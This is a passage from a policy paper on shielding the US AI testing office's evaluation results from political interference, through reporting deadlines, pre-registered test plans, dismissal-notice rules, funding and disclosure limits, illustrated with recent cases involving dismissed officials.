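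Verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. A victim of a catastrophe could sue only over a death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused it. Some protection is reasonable, since few insurers would cover a small firm against a disaster that kills hundreds of people. But victims could not recover damages from a verifier that was merely careless, so the public would have to rely on the under secretary to revoke its license.

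### Comparing the options

The table compares these arrangements with CAISI as it stands.

| | Head's protection from the president | Access to unreleased models | Expertise | Money | Who might capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | None | By agreement | Small specialist staff, with help from security agencies | $10 million a year from Congress | The White House or developers |
| Office under Congress | Strong, if it only tests and reports | Probably by agreement | Congress would have to build it | Congress can end it in one budget | Party leaders or developers' lobbyists |
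| PCAOB-style corporation | Little | A law could compel it | Can pay high salaries | Compulsory fees | The parent agency, or developers through job offers |
| Research center or national laboratory | Some, through its contract | Through its sponsor | Strong on weapons and classified work | The sponsor's budget | The sponsor, or developers whose models it uses |
| Licensed verifier | Strong for its head, but the government can revoke the license | A law would compel it | Varies by firm | Developers' payments | The developers that hire it |

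An office under Congress looks better suited to checking CAISI's work than to replacing it. GAO already has a legal right to most of CAISI's records, so it could compare the staff's drafts with the published reports and tell Congress about any suspicious changes. The audit would probably finish too late to affect a model's release, but a director who expected one would have more reason not to change the findings. The FRONTIER Act gives GAO a similar job, reporting every year on whether private verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

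A research center would be the easiest to add, because NIST already has one and could pay it to run some of the tests. CAISI could keep its agreements with developers while the center supplied extra staff and computers. The main obstacle is that a single large contract could use up most of CAISI's budget.

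## What can protect test results if the head can be dismissed?

A legal duty to report test results by a deadline would probably protect them best, because it applies to whoever is running the office. A rule that makes the president explain a dismissal is much weaker, as the 2025 dismissals of inspectors general showed. Both rules are more likely to survive a court challenge than a for-cause rule, because neither stops the president from dismissing the head. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. This gives both rules some support, although a rule written for a single office is not quite a general one.

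### A deadline for publication

Congress could require a public summary of the test results within 30 days of a model's release, with any details that would help an attacker placed in a classified annex for a few congressional committees. H.R. 9363 instead leaves publication to the director.

Outsiders can sometimes go to court to enforce a duty to publish. Since 2022, Congress has required the White House budget office to post its apportionments online within two business days. These documents control when agencies may spend their money. The budget office took the website down in March 2025. Two watchdog groups sued, and Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. OMB* (2025) that removing the documents was illegal. The website returned in August. The groups could sue because the law entitled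 the public to see the documents, whereas perhaps nobody could sue over an unqualified director. But a five-month delay would be far too long for a warning about a new model.

The easiest way to avoid a duty to publish is to put everything in the classified annex. In December 2019, Congress gave the director of national intelligence 30 days to produce an unclassified report on the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist. The director's office sent Congress a classified report and said it could not release more. The public version appeared in February 2021, under a new president. A law for CAISI should therefore list what the public summary must contain, such as the model's name, the hazards tested, the main scores and any planned tests that the office dropped. A president could still classify the scores, but the committees would have them.

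### Reports that nobody clears first

The National Taxpayer Advocate runs an office inside the IRS that helps people with tax problems. By law, the advocate sends two reports a year directly to Congress's tax committees, and nobody at the IRS, the Treasury Department or the White House budget office may review them first. The treasury secretary appoints the advocate without a Senate vote, much as the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director. Nina Olson held the post from 2001 to 2019 and regularly criticized the IRS in her reports.

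The executive branch has not fully accepted rules of this kind. One law required the privacy officer at the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress without prior comment or amendment by superiors. In 2008, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the department and the White House could review the reports anyway, because the president must be able to supervise subordinates. *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. Congress could weaken the argument by letting the commerce secretary add separate comments to CAISI's reports and forbidding the secretary only to delay or change them.

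A rule against prior clearance also can't stop a director from softening a report to keep the job.

### Fixing the test plan in advance

Before a model arrives, the staff could write down which hazards they will test, how many attempts the model will get, and what score would count as dangerous. They could leave a copy with GAO, sealed so that the developer could not train the model for the tests. The director of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office has a related power, since operational testing of a major weapon may not begin until the director approves the plan in writing.

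Medical research provides some evidence that setting a study's plan in advance can change its results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials of heart treatments funded by a federal institute. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other changes in the trials may explain part of the drop.

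A director under pressure could still write a narrow plan. The staff also need to be able to change a plan, as the o1 testers did when they fixed faults and reran their tests. The rule should allow changes but require the staff to record the date, the reason and the name of whoever ordered each one. If a new acting director canceled the biology tests, GAO would have evidence of it.

### Who sees the results early?

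The government already limits early access to its most important economic figures. Under Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, agencies publish release dates in advance. The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers gives the president the figures shortly before the public receives them, and officials may not comment until after the release.

The directive has held up fairly well, but there is no real penalty for breaking it. In June 2018, about an hour before the jobs report came out, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to it. Traders correctly took this as a sign of good news. Trump faced no consequences. The White House budget office can also rewrite the directive without Congress.

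The published schedule may be more useful than the limits on access. The BLS announces the dates of its jobs reports in advance, so people notice if one doesn't appear. Weak figures kept appearing on schedule after Erika McEntarfer's dismissal. CAISI can't publish a calendar of secret model launches, but it could log every evaluation it begins and publish each entry when the model comes out, so that a missing report would be obvious.

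CAISI also can't keep its results from everyone until publication, because the developer needs time to fix a problem and the security agencies may need to prepare for it. A workable rule would give the developer and the agencies the staff's findings at the same time, record who had seen them, and require anyone who wants a correction to request it in writing.

### Scientific-integrity rules

Scientific-integrity policies forbid officials to suppress or alter scientific findings for political reasons. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, had one of the stronger policies in September 2019, when Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama. Government forecasters in Birmingham correctly told the public that it did not, and NOAA then issued an unsigned statement criticizing them.

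An outside panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the policy. He received no punishment, and the Senate confirmed him as NOAA's head in 2025. The policy led to a public account of what had happened but did not bind the Commerce officials who had pressed NOAA for the statement.

These policies are also easy to change. In May 2025, an executive order withdrew the revisions made under President Biden and told agencies to put a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. Congress could write stronger rules into a statute, but the House Science Committee's substitute for H.R. 9363 would do little to protect results. It would require NIST's internal review of the center's publications only as far as the director considers "practicable and appropriate," so an acting director could skip the review. The clause also would not affect a report that the director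 decides not to publish.

### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies. Congress created many of the posts in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. A president may dismiss an inspector general for any reason but must explain the decision to Congress. Since 2008, the president has had to give that explanation 30 days before the dismissal.

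Presidents generally gave Congress notice but little explanation. In 2020, Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the intelligence community and the State Department, telling Congress only that he no longer had confidence in them. He put both on leave immediately, so the 30-day notice period gave them no time to finish their work. At least one federal court had already accepted a loss of confidence as a sufficient reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General*.

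Congress tightened the law in 2022. A president must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons," for removing an inspector general, and may put one on leave during the notice period only with a specific justification. President Biden made the first removal under the new wording after notifying Congress in March 2024 that he would remove the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board.

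On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities," according to an Associated Press story on AccessWDUN (2025). Their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. On January 28, Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump to request the notice and reasons Congress had not received. He had not replied by September, according to CBS News.

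Eight of the inspectors general sued. Justice Department lawyers argued that the president could dismiss them "at any time and with no preconditions." They said the notice rule was in a separate sentence of the statute, "with no grammatical connection" to the sentence on removal (AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*). They also argued that the limits on removal were unconstitutional.

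Judge Ana Reyes ruled on September 24, eight months after the dismissals. She called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). To get their jobs back, the inspectors general had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. Reyes held that losing 30 days of work did not qualify. If they had been reinstated, Trump could also have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

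She put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for a final ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. By then, the inspectors general had been out of office for about 18 months.

The administration had meanwhile filled some of the posts. The new inspector general for Veterans Affairs, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she would investigate. Trump also replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices. One of those replaced, René Rocque at the Education Department, had told Congress that officials there were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts. The 2022 law allowed these replacements as long as each new acting head already worked in an inspector general's office.

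A notice rule therefore works as long as the president follows it or Congress reacts to a violation. Lawfare (2025) predicted within days of the dismissals that the inspectors general's independence would depend less on legal protections than on whether Congress defended them. Two senior senators objected in 2025, but the Senate went on confirming replacements.

A notice rule for CAISI could be somewhat stronger. It should put the notice and the dismissal in the same sentence:

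> No dismissal of the Director shall take effect until 30 days after the Secretary sends Congress the specific reasons for it and a list of all unfinished evaluations and unpublished findings.

Thirty days matter more at CAISI than in most offices, because an entire evaluation could take place in that time. A judge might be more willing to treat losing that time as irreparable harm. But a court might decide that even a month's delay interferes too much with the president's power to remove officials. Under *Perkins*, the rule is more likely to be upheld if the secretary appoints and dismisses the director.

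### Career deputies and civil-service protection

If the director's post is vacant, a career deputy could take over the duty to report. Under civil service law, an agency may dismiss most career employees "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service," and must give them notice and a chance to respond.

This protection faced a serious challenge in 2026. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that the administration has cited the president's Article II powers to dismiss hundreds of career officials without following these procedures. In March the Merit Systems Protection Board accepted the argument in a case about two immigration judges, holding that "no entity, including Congress or the Board," may restrict the president's power to remove them. A federal appeals court agreed to have all its judges hear the case, which could well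 reach the Supreme Court.

A federal judge in New York came to the opposite conclusion on October 26. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) ruled that the government had illegally dismissed Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor and the daughter of the former FBI director. Her superiors had rated her work "outstanding" from 2019 through 2024, and the dismissal email cited only Article II. The judge awarded her back pay up to December 2025, when she took another job. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Illegally Fired Prosecutor in Epstein-Maxwell Cases, Judge Rules*. In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's lawsuit go ahead, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*.

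The job protections of CAISI's scientists are probably harder to attack than those of prosecutors or immigration judges, because the scientists have no legal authority over other people. But a deputy who could send reports over the secretary's objection would look more like an officer, whose protection is easier to attack. The statute would also have to rule out reclassifying the deputy's job as a policymaking one, as it would for the director's.

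Comey's case also shows how slowly the law works. She won 15 months after her dismissal, and an AI model tested on her last day would probably have been out of date by then. The prospect of back pay may make a deputy more willing to refuse an illegal order, but it doesn't ensure that a report is published on time.

Congress could require an outside panel's consent before anyone dismisses the deputy. The director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, has this kind of protection. The administration dismissed Michael Abramowitz from that post without the approval of an advisory board, which had no quorum because the administration had removed its members. A court blocked his dismissal, and an appeals court refused to suspend that order while the case continued, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Abramowitz got more relief than the inspectors general did,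 though he also had to go to court.

### Money that lasts longer than a year

Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time. It could give CAISI money that remains available for several years, or require large developers to pay a fee. Drug companies have paid such fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the money has helped the agency hire more reviewers and work faster. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal, which gives the companies some influence over it.

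Funding that doesn't depend on an annual vote protects an office from Congress better than it protects the office from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress. But in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. A law for CAISI should therefore set a minimum amount that the office must spend on testing each year. Even then, the White House could delay the money through apportionment.

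### A dangerous finding eight days before launch

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model on July 1, 2027, and plans to release it on July 30. On July 22, two scientists confirm that the model, with its safeguards off, can take control of a simulated water plant without human help. The director tells the commerce secretary the next day, and the secretary dismisses the director on July 26.

The table compares what would happen under H.R. 9363 and under a mandatory reporting law that combines several of the safeguards above.

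| Date | Optional publication | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | The staff begin work under an internal plan | The staff leave a sealed plan with GAO and begin work |
| July 22 | The result starts no deadline | The result starts a 24-hour deadline |
| July 23 | The director tells the secretary | The deputy also alerts the developer, the security agencies and a few committee leaders in Congress |
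| July 26 | A new acting director shelves the report | The duty to finish the report passes to the deputy |
| July 30 | The developer may release the model | The developer may release the model, but Congress knows about the danger |
| August 29 | No report is due | The public summary is due |
| May 2028 | The secretary's yearly report to Congress is due | The yearly report is due |

Under H.R. 9363, the acting director could legally shelve the report. The bill does require the secretary to send two committees a yearly report describing new AI capabilities that affect national security. That report is due 90 days after the president's budget, so the next one would arrive about nine months after the launch, and it would not have to name the model.

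The finding could still get out. The dismissed director might already have sent it to the National Security Council, though that is part of the White House. Federal law protects employees' right to give information to Congress, and the bill, which forbids making a developer's information public, does not forbid showing it to a committee in confidence. But a scientist who had just seen the director dismissed might not want to take the risk.

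The test records should at least survive the head's dismissal, because federal law forbids agencies from destroying them without authorization. But an administration might reject such a law. In 2026 the Justice Department declared a similar law on presidential records unconstitutional, and a judge ordered White House staff to obey it anyway, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026).

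Under mandatory reporting, the alert would go out three days before the dismissal, and firing the director would not call it back. The secretary's best chance to suppress the finding would come earlier, by stopping the test before anyone confirmed the result. The law should therefore cover interrupted tests as well:

> The Deputy Director shall notify the developer, the Secretary and the designated members of Congress within 24 hours after two career scientists confirm a severe capability, or after any official stops a planned test. The Secretary may comment separately but shall not delay or change the notice.

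This clause would protect the information but might not protect the water plants, because the developer could still release the model on July 30 and only the executive branch could try to stop it. A 24-hour deadline also increases the risk of a false alarm, which could delay a developer's launch. Two scientists can make the same mistake, so the first notice should be confidential and clearly marked as preliminary.

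### What does disclosure cost?

Developers have good reason to keep some of what testers learn secret, because a report could reveal how a company's safeguards work or what an unreleased product can do. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A law that requires reports must therefore explicitly authorize the disclosures it calls for, or cautious staff will leave out too much.

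Congress could replace H.R. 9363's broad consent rule with one that keeps confidential the documents, code and safeguard designs a developer hands over, but lets the office publish the scores from its own staff's tests. The developer could have five days to point out any secrets in the draft summary, but it could not remove a score because it was embarrassing.

Security is a stronger reason for delay. Software researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. CAISI could publish a general warning on time and withhold the details of how to exploit the flaw until the developer had repaired the model. If anyone can download the model, as with many Chinese systems, a repair won't reach the copies people already have, and it may never be safe for CAISI to publish those details. The confidential notices to Congress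 could also leak, so they should go to a few members rather than whole committees.

The harm to cooperation is the hardest to estimate. A developer that expects a damaging report may withhold its next model from testing. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the American institute after it published results on their models, but none of those results was alarming enough to threaten a launch.

Aviation offers some evidence for confidentiality. Since 1976, NASA has collected safety reports from pilots and others, removed the names and passed on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for honest mistakes. The program has received more than two million reports. But the program depends on people describing events that nobody else may have seen, whereas CAISI produces its own evidence once it has a model.

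Confidential notices to Congress would probably not make developers much less willing to cooperate, because they already share their models with several agencies. Publishing a damaging result under the model's name would discourage them more. If developers began to withdraw as a result, Congress would have to accept vaguer public summaries or make access compulsory.
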